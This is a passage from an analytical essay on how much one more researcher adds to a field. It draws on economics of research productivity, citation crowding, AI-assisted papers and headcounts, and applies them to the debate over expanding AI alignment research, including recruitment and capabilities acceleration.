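With logarithmic returns, N researchers produce c × ln N, where c is a constant. The average per researcher is c × ln N / N. One more researcher adds about c/N, which is 1/ln N of the average.

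| Returns | Marginal ÷ mean, 100 researchers | 1,000 researchers | 10,000 researchers | Extra output from doubling a field of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, lambda = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Power, lambda = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 68% |
| Power, lambda = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 41% |
| Logarithmic | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 10% |

The power function assumes that lambda is the same at every field size. It also assumes that two people half as able as average can replace one average person, which is implausible if a field's output consists mostly of discoveries that only exceptional people make. And it holds everything else fixed, so it doesn't apply when a newcomer takes someone else's post, as many of the Soviet mathematicians did.

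Logarithmic returns would arise if a field always did its most valuable projects first and the best was worth 100, the second 50, the third 33 and so on. This is a reasonable description of a field with a fixed list of problems. But the figure of 0.14 also depends on where the curve starts. Under the formula, a field with one researcher produces nothing, and returns fall steeply from the second researcher onwards. If instead the first hundred or so researchers hardly reduce each other's output, so that total output is proportional to ln(1 + N/100), the ratio at 1,000 researchers is 0.38. Anyone who uses 0.14 is therefore assuming that crowding began almost with the field's first researchers.

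### Falling output per researcher

The best-known evidence of falling returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured America's research effort by dividing its spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of male graduates. This effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity (how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) has been flat or declining. They found the same pattern in narrower areas such as crop yields and computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

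These figures show that the mean contribution to progress has fallen, but not how an additional researcher's contribution compares with today's mean. Suppose chip research has 18 times as many people as before and progresses at the same rate. This could happen because the remaining problems are 18 times harder and everyone's work is needed. Lambda could then be 1, and losing half of the researchers would halve the rate of progress. The same trend could also appear if the problems are no harder and most of the researchers duplicate one another's work. Lambda would then be close to 0, and losing half of them would change very little.

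Economists separate these possibilities by adding the existing stock of ideas, A, to the formula:

new ideas per year = c × A^φ × L^λ.

If phi is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, each discovery leaves fewer or harder ones for later researchers. The three usual explanations for falling productivity have different implications for a newcomer.

If ideas are becoming harder to find, the mean falls for everyone, newcomers included, and the ratio of marginal to mean stays at lambda.

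Duplication lowers lambda. Suppose a field has 100 open problems, each researcher picks one at random, and everyone solves the problem they pick. With 100 researchers, the field would solve about 63 different problems on average, or 0.63 per researcher. The next researcher has a 37 percent chance of picking a problem nobody else has picked, so the ratio of marginal to mean is 0.58. With 200 researchers, the ratio falls to 0.31, but if the field also had 200 problems, it would still be about 0.58. Duplication therefore depends on the number of researchers per open problem, and a field that finds new problems as fast as it recruits people need not become more crowded.

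The third explanation is that newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge" in 2009, and found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age, specialising more and working in larger teams. The extra learning makes each newcomer more expensive and delays their contribution. It also makes a newcomer who already has the relevant training more valuable than one who still needs it.

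### Less able researchers

A fourth explanation is that the average researcher is less able than before. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (forthcoming in the American Economic Review), Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021. Research employs a larger share of the workforce than it used to, and if the ablest people were already in research in 1960, the additional researchers must be less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu don't claim that people in general became less able.

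Ekerdt and Wu can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from what people earn and which jobs they choose. They define researchers as people who work in science, engineering or a related occupation and name research or development as their main activity. They estimate the share of researchers in each occupation from a survey of college graduates, then apply these shares to census data going back to 1960.

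An earlier draft, Ekerdt and Wu (2024), reports that by 2017 researchers had risen from 0.6 to 1.4 percent of the labour force, while the share of college graduates who do research had fallen from 5.6 to about 3.7 percent. So the research workforce grew because far more people went to college.

In Ekerdt and Wu's model, people differ in a general ability useful in any graduate job, an ability specific to research, and an ability specific to other graduate work. They go to college if it is worth the cost to them, then choose the kind of work that suits them better. Ekerdt and Wu use two facts about earnings to estimate how widely these abilities vary.

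The first is that researchers' earnings have become more unequal, as have those of other graduates. If a growing group takes in people much less able than its existing members, its range of ability widens, and its range of pay should widen too. The larger the increase in inequality, the less able the additional people must have been.

The second comes from following individuals between 2010 and 2015. People who switched between research and other work were probably close to indifferent between the two, so their pay indicates the ability of researchers on the margin. After adjusting for gender and ethnicity, Ekerdt and Wu find that people who left research had earned 5 percent less than those who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had earned 13 percent more than those who stayed in other work. These results suggest that research still attracts able graduates and that its least committed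 members are only slightly less able than the rest.

Most of the estimated decline therefore comes from the expansion of college education. This part can be reproduced from the 2024 parameters, under which general ability follows a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1.335. If the ablest 10.5 percent of people go to college, as in 1960, the average graduate has 12.4 times the ability of the median person. If the ablest 37 percent go, as in 2017, the figure is 5.6 times, or 55 percent lower. How graduates sort themselves between research and other work offsets a little of this fall, and the 2024 estimate for researchers was a fall of 49 percent.

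### How much to trust the estimate

The largest assumption is that the whole rise in earnings inequality among graduates comes from changes in who goes to college and who does research. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that earnings could also have become more unequal because employers now pay more for the same differences in ability. In their sensitivity tests, the estimated decline is about 15 percent smaller if a tenth of the increase in inequality among both researchers and other graduates has some other cause.

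They also assume that the distribution of ability in the population stayed the same, so the estimate would miss any general rise in ability from better schools or nutrition. Immigration also complicates the estimate. When they attribute every difference between immigrants and people born in the United States to ability, the estimated fall since 1970 shrinks from 37.6 to 31.7 percent. They consider this an extreme case, because it implies that the average immigrant researcher is better than about 95 percent of American-born workers.

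Other evidence supports the direction of the change. American scientists and engineers who were young in the late 1990s had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those who were young around 1980, while other workers' scores did not shift this way. Denmark greatly expanded its PhD places after 2002, and the average IQ of new PhD students then fell substantially, according to a study that Ekerdt and Wu cite.

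Patents show a decline too. Ekerdt and Wu compared inventors whose patents were granted in the same year and area of technology, and adjusted for the number of co-inventors. Those who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 42 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The comparison covers only the first ten years of each inventor's career, which reduces the advantage of experience but can't remove it. If new inventors now have more to learn, they would do worse at first even if they were as able as earlier ones.

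Earnings also measure whatever employers pay for. If the ability to make a major discovery has little to do with pay, average ability could have halved with few major discoveries lost, or the loss could have been greater than the estimate implies.

### What this implies for a newcomer

The same parameters suggest that a newcomer's relative ability, q, depends heavily on where that person comes from. In 2017, someone only just able enough to go to college had 1.6 times the ability of the median person, or 28 percent of the average graduate's, so q is about 0.28 if a field grows by drawing such people into higher education. If it recruits graduates who are already doing other work, the small pay gap between those who left research and those who stayed suggests a q of around 0.95. With a lambda of 0.75, a newcomer only just able enough for college adds about 0.21 of the mean, and a graduate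 recruited from other work adds about 0.71.

A halving of average ability across American research therefore doesn't mean each growing field has been recruiting worse people. A field of a few hundred researchers can double by attracting people from neighbouring fields without changing how many people go to college. Science as a whole then loses the work those people would have done elsewhere, as with the outsiders who entered a field after a star's death.

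Correcting for ability also makes ideas look less hard to find. Ekerdt and Wu report in their 2024 draft that the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017 while productivity growth was roughly constant, so growth per researcher fell to about a sixth of its 1960 level. If the average researcher in 2017 had about half the ability of the average researcher in 1960, growth per unit of ability fell only to about a third. In their summary of the latest results, Ekerdt and Wu say the decline is half of that documented in earlier research.

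To calculate phi, the 2024 draft sets lambda to 1 and assumes that the number of researchers grew by 2.6 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent. If ability is constant, phi is −0.72. Allowing for the fall in ability raises phi to 0.07, which makes predicted long-run income growth 1.85 times higher. But a sixfold increase over those 57 years is 3.1 percent a year, not 2.6. With that rate, phi would rise from about −1.1 to −0.3, and predicted growth would be 1.6 times higher. The correction is large either way, but with the higher rate phi stays negative, which means that past discoveries still make new ones harder to find.

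Phi affects how long a researcher's contribution lasts. Suppose productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year, and an additional researcher today adds one idea to the stock. If phi is −0.72, that idea makes later ones slightly harder to find, and after 50 years the stock is only 0.58 of an idea larger than it would have been without the additional researcher, who has partly brought forward what others would have found anyway. If phi is 0.07, the idea makes later ones slightly easier to find, and after 50 years the stock is larger by 1.05 ideas.

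None of this determines lambda, because the trend data allow economists to estimate only the ratio of lambda to 1 − φ. A lambda of 1 with a phi of 0.07 fits the data as well as a lambda of 0.5 with a phi of 0.54. As Ekerdt and Wu point out, both pairs give the same forecast of long-run growth. But an average newcomer adds the full mean contribution under the first pair and only half of it under the second. Estimating lambda itself requires events like the migrations and purges described in the previous section, which are scarce.

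### Differences between researchers at the margin

Multiplying the mean by λ × q accounts only for a newcomer's ability. But two equally able researchers can differ in how much more they would achieve with extra time, money or staff. For example, a researcher with three promising projects and nobody to run them would gain more from extra staff than one with a full laboratory and no spare ideas.

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimate such differences from researchers' own expectations. Scientific output has no market price, so they ask a nationally representative sample of researchers how much they would give up for more resources. Someone who would give up a lot for another assistant presumably expects to achieve a lot with one. They find that productivity is very skewed, and calculate that distributing the existing budget more efficiently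 could be worth billions of dollars. They think better ways of identifying talented scientists could also bring large gains.

Reallocation can raise output only if some researchers would achieve more than others with the next dollar. If so, the value of growth depends on how a field distributes its resources as well as on its size. A newcomer may add more than the formula predicts by using resources that a well-funded colleague could barely use, but may reduce the field's total output by taking them from a colleague who badly needs them. However, the estimates rely on researchers' beliefs about their own productivity. An overconfident researcher would offer more for resources and so appear more productive. Even if the beliefs are accurate, a funder can't rely on asking applicants how productive they are, because they would have a reason to exaggerate.

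### Crowded attention

Newcomers can also make it harder for their colleagues' work to get noticed. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers per year, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. The table shows their figures for electrical and electronic engineering.

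| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 1% of papers | Citations to the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | just over 20% |

Chu and Evans suggest that people with more papers than they can read rely on the ones everyone knows. Few new ideas then gather enough readers to challenge the established work, because new ideas arrive so quickly. If this is right, an additional researcher could make a real discovery that the field fails to use.

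The result seems to conflict with the finding, reported earlier, that citations have spread over more papers during the past century, but they could both be true if a field's new papers share their early citations more evenly while old classics take a growing share of all citations. Field size is also hard to separate from age, since most fields grow as they get older, and an older field has had more time to agree on its classics. And a stable list of famous papers is partly a sign of success, because if a field has found the right method, people will keep citing the paper that introduced it.

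### Races to publish first

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied another harmful effect of crowding in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Structural biologists deposit each result in a shared database, which records when the work began and objective measures of how well the structure fits the experimental data. Most fields have no measure of a finding's quality this precise.

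In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein predicted how important each protein structure would be from what was known before anyone had solved it. The most promising structures attracted more competing teams, who finished faster and did worse work. The work might have been worse because important proteins are harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists in large publicly funded consortia, who had less reason to care about publishing first. Among them, the link between a protein's importance and poor quality was weaker, which suggests that haste caused much of the problem.

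A newcomer who joins such a race can therefore lower the value of other people's work. The field gets the structure a little sooner but may have to solve it again. This harm doesn't appear in the newcomer's record, and it mainly affects the most important problems, because those are the ones people race to solve.

Citations can hide the duplication. In another study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein compared teams that had independently solved the same structure. The team that published second received about 20 percent fewer citations than the first, or 45 percent of the pair's total. Judged by citations alone, the second team contributed nearly as much as the first, even though the field already had the structure. The second result has some value as a check and might be better, but its marginal contribution is probably far below 45 percent of the total.

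### Papers written with AI

Language models can increase the number of papers without adding researchers. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues examined about two million papers on three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review. Researchers who appeared to have started using language models posted about a third more papers on one server and over 50 percent more on the other two. This is an association, and researchers may start using these tools when they have more to write up.

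The study also found that polished writing had become a worse sign of quality. More complex prose went with a higher chance of journal publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. Reviewers who use good writing as a quick guide to competence will therefore find it harder to identify able newcomers, who have only short records to judge by.

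Some of the additional papers add very little. In 2025 Tulsi Suchak and colleagues looked at papers that used freely available data from an American health survey to link a single factor to a single disease. About four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many left out other likely causes or used only part of the data without giving a reason. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools helped people mass-produce these papers, but couldn't show this for individual papers.

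Using AI to do research may also make crowding worse. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower. The threefold difference may not be an effect of AI, since the most productive scientists may have adopted the tools first. The narrowing matters more for a newcomer, because it suggests that researchers are gathering around problems with plenty of data and leaving others open.

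### The case that growth has not diluted science

Some researchers reject the premise that research has become less productive. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* follows American firms and their patents over 46 years. It reports that patents per researcher rose, that high-quality patenting showed little general decline, and that the link between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable. It also reports that the part of growth unrelated to patents fell. If this is right, the slowdown that Bloom and colleagues measured has causes outside research, and blaming it on research understates researchers' productivity. But firms can also patent more because patents have become more useful in court, and patents don't cover most of what academic scientists produce.

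Cole and Meyer found that the share of new physicists whose work was cited held steady as hiring changed. People sometimes use this finding to make the same case for academic science, but a physicist needed only one citation to count, which is a very low standard.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring progress in percentages. Bloom and colleagues count 1.5 percent growth as the same amount of progress in any year. But if productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year from 1960 to 2017, it more than doubles, and a 1.5 percent gain at the end is 2.35 times as large in absolute terms as one at the start. With six times as many researchers, the annual gain per researcher falls to a sixth of its 1960 level in percentage terms, but only to 39 percent in absolute terms. If average ability also fell by 49 percent, the absolute gain per unit of ability is still 77 percent of what it was in 1960.

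A contribution here means an amount of value, which absolute gains measure more closely. By this measure, American researchers achieve much less per person than in 1960, but most of the decline comes from changes in who becomes a researcher, and only a small part from ideas becoming harder to find. This implies that an able newcomer today would add nearly as much value as an equally able one did in 1960.

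## How the evidence is used in the argument over alignment research

People who argue about whether alignment research should grow rarely estimate a returns parameter or a newcomer's relative ability. More often, they start from the belief that most research in any field is useless and infer that most alignment research is too.

### The argument by analogy

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) urged more people to work on recruiting and training others for AI safety. Bergal makes grants for such work at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. One commenter replied that very little of the good that people in AI safety do comes from their research. When asked whether this was because most current alignment work is useless, the commenter said that most of it was, since "most work in any field is useless" and it would be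 surprising if alignment were an exception.

An argument against expanding the field needs one more step:

1. Most work in any field is useless.
2. Alignment research is a field.
3. So most alignment research is useless.
4. So one more alignment researcher would add little.

The commenter accepted the first three steps and something close to the fourth, but said that the uselessness of most work was not the reason to doubt research's value. The commenter thought that people in AI safety help mostly by explaining the situation to others and by building tools that could help countries or companies coordinate. The commenter also thought that a few neglected lines of technical research deserved substantial investment.

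The first step of the argument is stronger than the evidence supports. The less-cited half of papers could account for anywhere from about 1 to 28 percent of a field's value, and the estimate that 85 percent of research is wasted is based almost entirely on clinical trials.

A weaker version of the third step is that most alignment research contributes much less than the average. This is probably true, because nearly every field measured shows this pattern. But nobody seems to have published data in 2025 or 2026 on how citations or expert ratings are distributed within alignment research, so the claim rests on evidence from other fields.

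The argument fails at the fourth step. As the example of ten researchers showed, hiring can be worthwhile even if most newcomers contribute less than they cost to employ, provided that newcomers do as well on average as the people before them. The fourth step requires showing that newcomers are less able than their predecessors, that more people don't produce more successes, or that the field's apparent successes are worth little. People in this debate have argued for each of these claims, but none follows from the first three steps.

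The next researcher may also add little even when past work was very useful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI systems under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8 percent even if alignment makes no further progress, down from 40–50 percent. On that estimate, all future alignment research together could reduce the risk by at most 8 percentage points. Transformer considers some of the biggest problems far from solved. But if Garriga-Alonso is right, the mean contribution so far could be high while the marginal contribution is close to zero.

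### Whether to recruit widely

Bergal argues that recruiting multiplies a person's impact, because someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on alignment nearly doubles what they would achieve alone. Bergal acknowledges that this works only if the direct work is worth doing and it is feasible to persuade people of similar talent.

Bergal's evidence mostly concerns persuasion. In 2023 the team at Coefficient Giving surveyed a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60 percent named a programme or organisation the team was funding, and a quarter named university groups. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours also credits much of the field's growth to active recruitment, but it appears to cite the same survey, so it adds little independent evidence.

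The survey left out people who went to the same events and then chose another career, so it can't show how often recruitment succeeds. A major influence may also only lead someone to start a career sooner. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, guesses that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell would probably have gone into AI governance anyway, but a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. If such cases are typical, a recruiter adds some months of the friend's career rather than all of it, and the multiplier is much smaller than two.

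Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, has moved away from broad recruitment. He used to suspect that the people who took AI seriously early on had been lucky. He now believes that they were skilled, that impact is heavy-tailed, and that outreach should target the very best people. He also thinks that people who need a softened message, or need to see others join first, will seldom think clearly about the subject.

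Ngo's conclusion depends more on the change from luck to skill than on the heavy tail, because if success were pure luck, every newcomer would be worth the mean. But a recruiter must also recognise skill in advance, which is hard when people have short records. For example, a recruiter with Ngo's present policy might well have passed over Ngo himself. He says that he needed a lot of social proof to get involved, and that meeting exceptional people afterwards changed how he thinks.

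Several things could explain Ngo's observation that the best thinkers tend to be those who arrived first, and he suggests some of them himself. People who invent a way of thinking look brilliant to everyone who later works within it. Early blogging may also have helped people develop in a way that is no longer possible. Someone who replied to Ngo pointed out that about a dozen people who attended one college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety. They seem more likely to have influenced one another as friends than to have each come to the field independently.

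Another reply gives Ngo some support. Its author hosted about eight retreats for around 60 people in 2022 and 2023, and formed an impression of how well at least half of them understood the core ideas of alignment. Only two met the author's standard. The author still favoured explaining the problem widely, because identifying the best people takes a lot of resources and is unreliable, and even very good people may never come across the right ideas if few others are discussing them.

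### Easy problems and important ones

Even capable recruits will contribute little if the field steers them towards the wrong problems. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth explains this with two imaginary graduates. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its sensors mislead the people overseeing it. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. He hasn't solved an important problem either, but he soon has modest results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. After enough cases like these, most of the remaining researchers work on problems that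 yield quick results.

Wentworth also says that newcomers avoid hard problems by reflex and justify it afterwards, and that AI companies reinforce this by favouring theories under which it is reasonable to keep building more powerful systems. He blames recruitment through student clubs, which he says bring in fairly typical science and engineering students. He thinks progress on the central problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate.

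The story of Alice and Bob explains why a field might drift towards easy problems, but it doesn't show that those problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth acknowledges this and assumes that most alignment researchers are working on the wrong problems. One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. The reviewer also said he was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a research training programme.

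In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Leo Gao offered a different analogy. He thinks that at least 90 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, do nothing to advance general AI, yet AI has progressed alarmingly fast. A field can therefore succeed even if most of its work is useless. In his *Shortform*, Gao writes that most research is useless even when done well, and he stresses the choice of direction. The 85 percent estimate does not count research that is done well but is useless because of its direction.

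Wentworth accepted that 90 percent of work in any field is bad, but he complained that in alignment the most *successful* work is bad too. This claim about the top of the distribution is much more damaging than a claim about the median. In the first section's example of a field of ten researchers, one discovery accounts for 80 of the total value of 100. If that celebrated discovery turns out to be worthless, the total falls to 20 and the mean from 10 to 2, while the median stays at 1.

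Gao replied that attention had been a poor guide to important work in AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and a paper on scaling laws that later shaped the industry went almost unnoticed at first. These examples show that a field can recover from ignoring its best work, but they don't show that alignment has such work to rediscover. Gao listed four areas he considered promising, including ways to oversee AI systems more capable than their overseers. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than humans, except for one approach within them. He also thought that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, could plausibly succeed if the field had about ten times as long.

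If Wentworth is right, a typical recruit from a student club would add little, but someone with the right technical training could add a lot. He wants physicists to enter the field and form a largely separate community. His argument therefore supports recruiting different people rather than keeping the field small.

### Whether researchers add up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, argues that a team of alignment researchers four times as large would not finish in a quarter of the time, even if the added researchers were capable. He says such people tend to start their own research programmes instead of speeding up existing ones.

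Soares also uses a toy model to show why time may matter more than the number of researchers. Suppose that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Any number of people can divide up 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take one person 25 years, and extra people can't speed them up. With 20 researchers, the job takes 50 years, and a 21st reduces this to just under 48. With 40 researchers, it takes 25 years, and a 41st makes no difference. Soares says his actual view is more complicated, but he expects time to be a key constraint.

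His observation about separate programmes can also support growth. Suppose that ten programmes each have an independent 3 percent chance of solving the problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 26.3 percent. An eleventh raises it to 28.5 percent, a gain of 2.2 percentage points, or 84 percent of the average gain from the first ten. Each new programme adds nearly as much as the one before it, even though none speeds up the others.

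People who favour growth often make this argument less formally. They point out that thousands of scientists may struggle with a problem for decades before one makes a breakthrough, while very few people have worked on alignment for long. A newcomer might be close to the crucial idea without knowing it. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away, and he achieved it two years later.

The argument depends on newcomers trying different things, and some critics think they mostly don't. In a debate held when the field had about 150 full-time technical researchers, one critic said that nearly all of the field's research agendas were at least five years old, even though new groups were appearing quickly. Most newcomers need guidance, so they join an existing agenda, and large communities tend to discourage departures from the consensus. The critic compared this with the COVID-19 pandemic,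 when more countries and researchers than ever could have experimented with policy, but most governments adopted similar measures. A supporter of growth replied that it would be very surprising if 150 people were the ideal number.

Both could be right. In the earlier example based on RNA interference, the eleventh programme would add much less than 2.2 points if it shared a fatal assumption with the other ten. A researcher who brings a new approach therefore adds more than an equally able one who joins a popular approach. This is also a reason for Wentworth's separate community.

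### Where alignment differs from established sciences

Alignment research is young and small, so its next researcher should add more, relative to the field's mean, than the next researcher in physics or medicine. Under the gentler version of logarithmic returns in the previous section, the next researcher adds 72 percent of the mean contribution in a field of 100 researchers, compared with 38 percent in a field of 1,000. Researchers in a less crowded field should also duplicate less of each other's work.

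But a problem may be untouched because nobody can get started on it. Wentworth describes a newcomer, Carol, who reaches the hard part of a problem and sees no way to begin, so she goes back to something easier. If many people do the same, the tractable topics could be crowded even though the field is small and almost nobody works on its most important problems.

Newcomers to alignment may also be less likely than the Soviet mathematicians were to take someone else's place. One commenter under Bergal's post expects much more money for AI safety soon, partly from donors connected with the AI company Anthropic, and thinks good people and projects will then be scarcer than funds. If so, a newcomer would mostly fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. But experienced researchers' time could still be scarce. The critic of growth in the earlier debate said that many of the people most likely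 to make progress were busy dealing with newcomers.

The lack of agreed measures of success makes it harder to apply the evidence from other fields. Researchers can test whether a drug helps patients, but nobody can yet check whether a method would control an AI system much more capable than people. As a result, experts disagree sharply. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* doubts the value of mathematical approaches because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, while Wentworth thinks that most experimental work avoids the real problem. The website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the entire current approach to AI appears to be a dead end for alignment (*Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*). On the forum LessWrong, one reviewer gave Wentworth's essay a score of −4 and another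 gave it +4.

These critics may all agree that most alignment research is useless, but they disagree about which parts are useful. A funder who cut everything that at least one of them rejects would have little left to fund.

This uncertainty has opposite effects on the value of a newcomer. If nobody can tell good alignment research from bad, the field will reward and copy the wrong work, which lowers the average researcher's contribution. But funders will also struggle to identify the best candidates, so the people they reject may be nearly as good as those they fund. That weakens the case for recruiting only an elite. This objection applies less to Wentworth's preference for physicists than to most arguments for selective recruiting, because people can judge technical training without agreeing on which alignment research is good. His preference still assumes that such training predicts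 success in a field where few people agree on what counts as success.

Slow work is less valuable when time is short. Most of the basic research behind the five inventions in TRACES took more than 20 years to lead to an invention, and alignment researchers may not have that long. A student who needs several years of training, or a theorist whose results need decades of development, could be too late. Bergal replies that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved.

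A deadline may increase the value of work by people who can contribute quickly. In the first section's example, the field lost only 8 when it lost the researcher behind the discovery worth 80, because a rival was two years behind. But if developers needed the discovery before releasing a dangerous system next year, the rival would be too late, and the field would lose the whole 80. Researchers may therefore be worth employing even if others could eventually replace them.

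### Research that speeds up AI

Alignment research also differs from most sciences because its useful results may make the problem it is meant to solve more urgent. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade. Several worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. The technique helped turn language models into useful assistants. Other researchers with safety motives worked on WebGPT, a web-browsing model that was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the work on GPT-3 and justified building larger models partly as a way to help alignment research.

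Ngo thinks the launch of ChatGPT was one of the events that most accelerated AI, because it attracted many billions of dollars to the field. Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on human feedback at OpenAI, thinks the technique was not very important to ChatGPT, and that training the model on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect. Ngo objects that OpenAI's evaluators preferred a model trained with human feedback to a model over 100 times larger that, he says, had learned only from examples. This suggests that human feedback made models considerably more useful, but it does not show how long other developers would have taken to adopt it.

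Christiano also argued that holding back now would leave a backlog of easy improvements, which developers would later make all at once, so progress would then be faster and more dangerous. This argument holds only if something limits how fast people can move once the easy improvements are gone. Ngo replies that people in AI safety have used the same reasoning to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, until hardly anything remained to limit the pace.

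Anyone who excuses work that accelerated AI because others would soon have done it should apply the same discount to alignment results. If a rival company would have built something like ChatGPT a year later, the researchers who helped to build it brought it forward by a year. Likewise, the inventors of a safety method that a rival group would have found a year later deserve credit for bringing it forward by a year. Ngo doesn't claim to know that accelerating AI was bad for the world, but he is more confident that people whose actions tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power.

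Counting the people who change sides isn't enough to tell how much harm recruitment does. One commenter under Bergal's post imagined a field with 10,000 researchers improving AI capabilities and 1,000 working on safety. A training programme then adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which the commenter considered a clear improvement. But the programme has also increased capabilities research by 5 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the extra 500 safety researchers add, which the ratio doesn't measure.

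A commenter from MATS gave figures more favourable to recruitment. The commenter guessed that a typical new safety researcher does enough good to offset the harm done by about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps only 10, and reported that the programme has eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. On either guess, MATS would do far more good than harm. However, the commenter classified people by job, and many of the people in Ngo's history had alignment jobs when they helped to advance AI.

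Some critics extend the charge to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which they trace partly to earlier efforts to interest people in the risks of AI. If these companies count as results of recruitment, the harm could exceed everything else recruitment achieved. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms so broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a community that had thought about the risks for years before most people took them seriously. He still finds it plausible that the overall effect has been negative. Bergal thinks that without these efforts the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding, and that recruitment is unlikely to speed up AI much now that so many other people are investing in it.

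Habryka expects some recruitment to be extremely good and some to be extremely bad. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to places that reward helping others understand what is happening. By that test, if two newcomers were equally able, one could help and the other do harm because of where they went to work.

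## A worked estimate for one more alignment researcher

In 2022, someone deciding whether to work on AI safety posted a table on the Effective Altruism Forum estimating the value of such a career. For each of several sets of beliefs about AI, the author started with the chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster, then divided it by the number of people expected to work in the field. If the chance is 10 percent and the field has 1,000 people, each person gets credit for a hundredth of a percentage point.

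The author knew that a few researchers might do most of the important work, but argued that people who haven't started yet should expect to contribute the mean, not the median, because they don't know where they will rank. That reasoning is sound if newcomers resemble the people already in the field. But the author mistakenly treated the mean contribution as what one more person would add. One reader replied that a field of 500 people seemed much more than half as likely to succeed as a field of 1,000, so the second 500 add less than the first.

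The author then added a correction based on how much of its chance of success the field would keep if it had half as many people. Any answer implies a returns parameter. If the answer is 70 percent, then under the power function described earlier, 0.5 to the power λ must equal 0.7, so λ is 0.51 and one more average researcher adds 51 percent of the mean. The author instead assumed that each extra researcher adds a fixed percentage less than the one before, which gives 38 percent of the mean for the same answer.

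### How many people work on the problem

The fullest recent count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* by Stephen McAleese. It lists 68 active organisations that do technical AI safety research, with the equivalent of 620 full-time staff. Organisations that work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects have another 489, for a total of about 1,100. In 2022, McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

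These figures are rough. The technical total includes security and model testing as well as alignment, and one organisation appears twice in the list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. More importantly, the count covers only people at organisations known for AI safety. It leaves out many others who do similar work at universities and companies without calling it AI safety. An academic researcher raised this problem, and McAleese accepted it.

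Counts of safety staff at AI companies depend heavily on who is included. McAleese lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic. Parmy Olson's Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026) reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 119 safety staff there by searching public profiles. Across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the firm found 373 among more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai included security staff, temporary fellows and people who work on protecting users' mental health, yet Anthropic said 119 was much too low.

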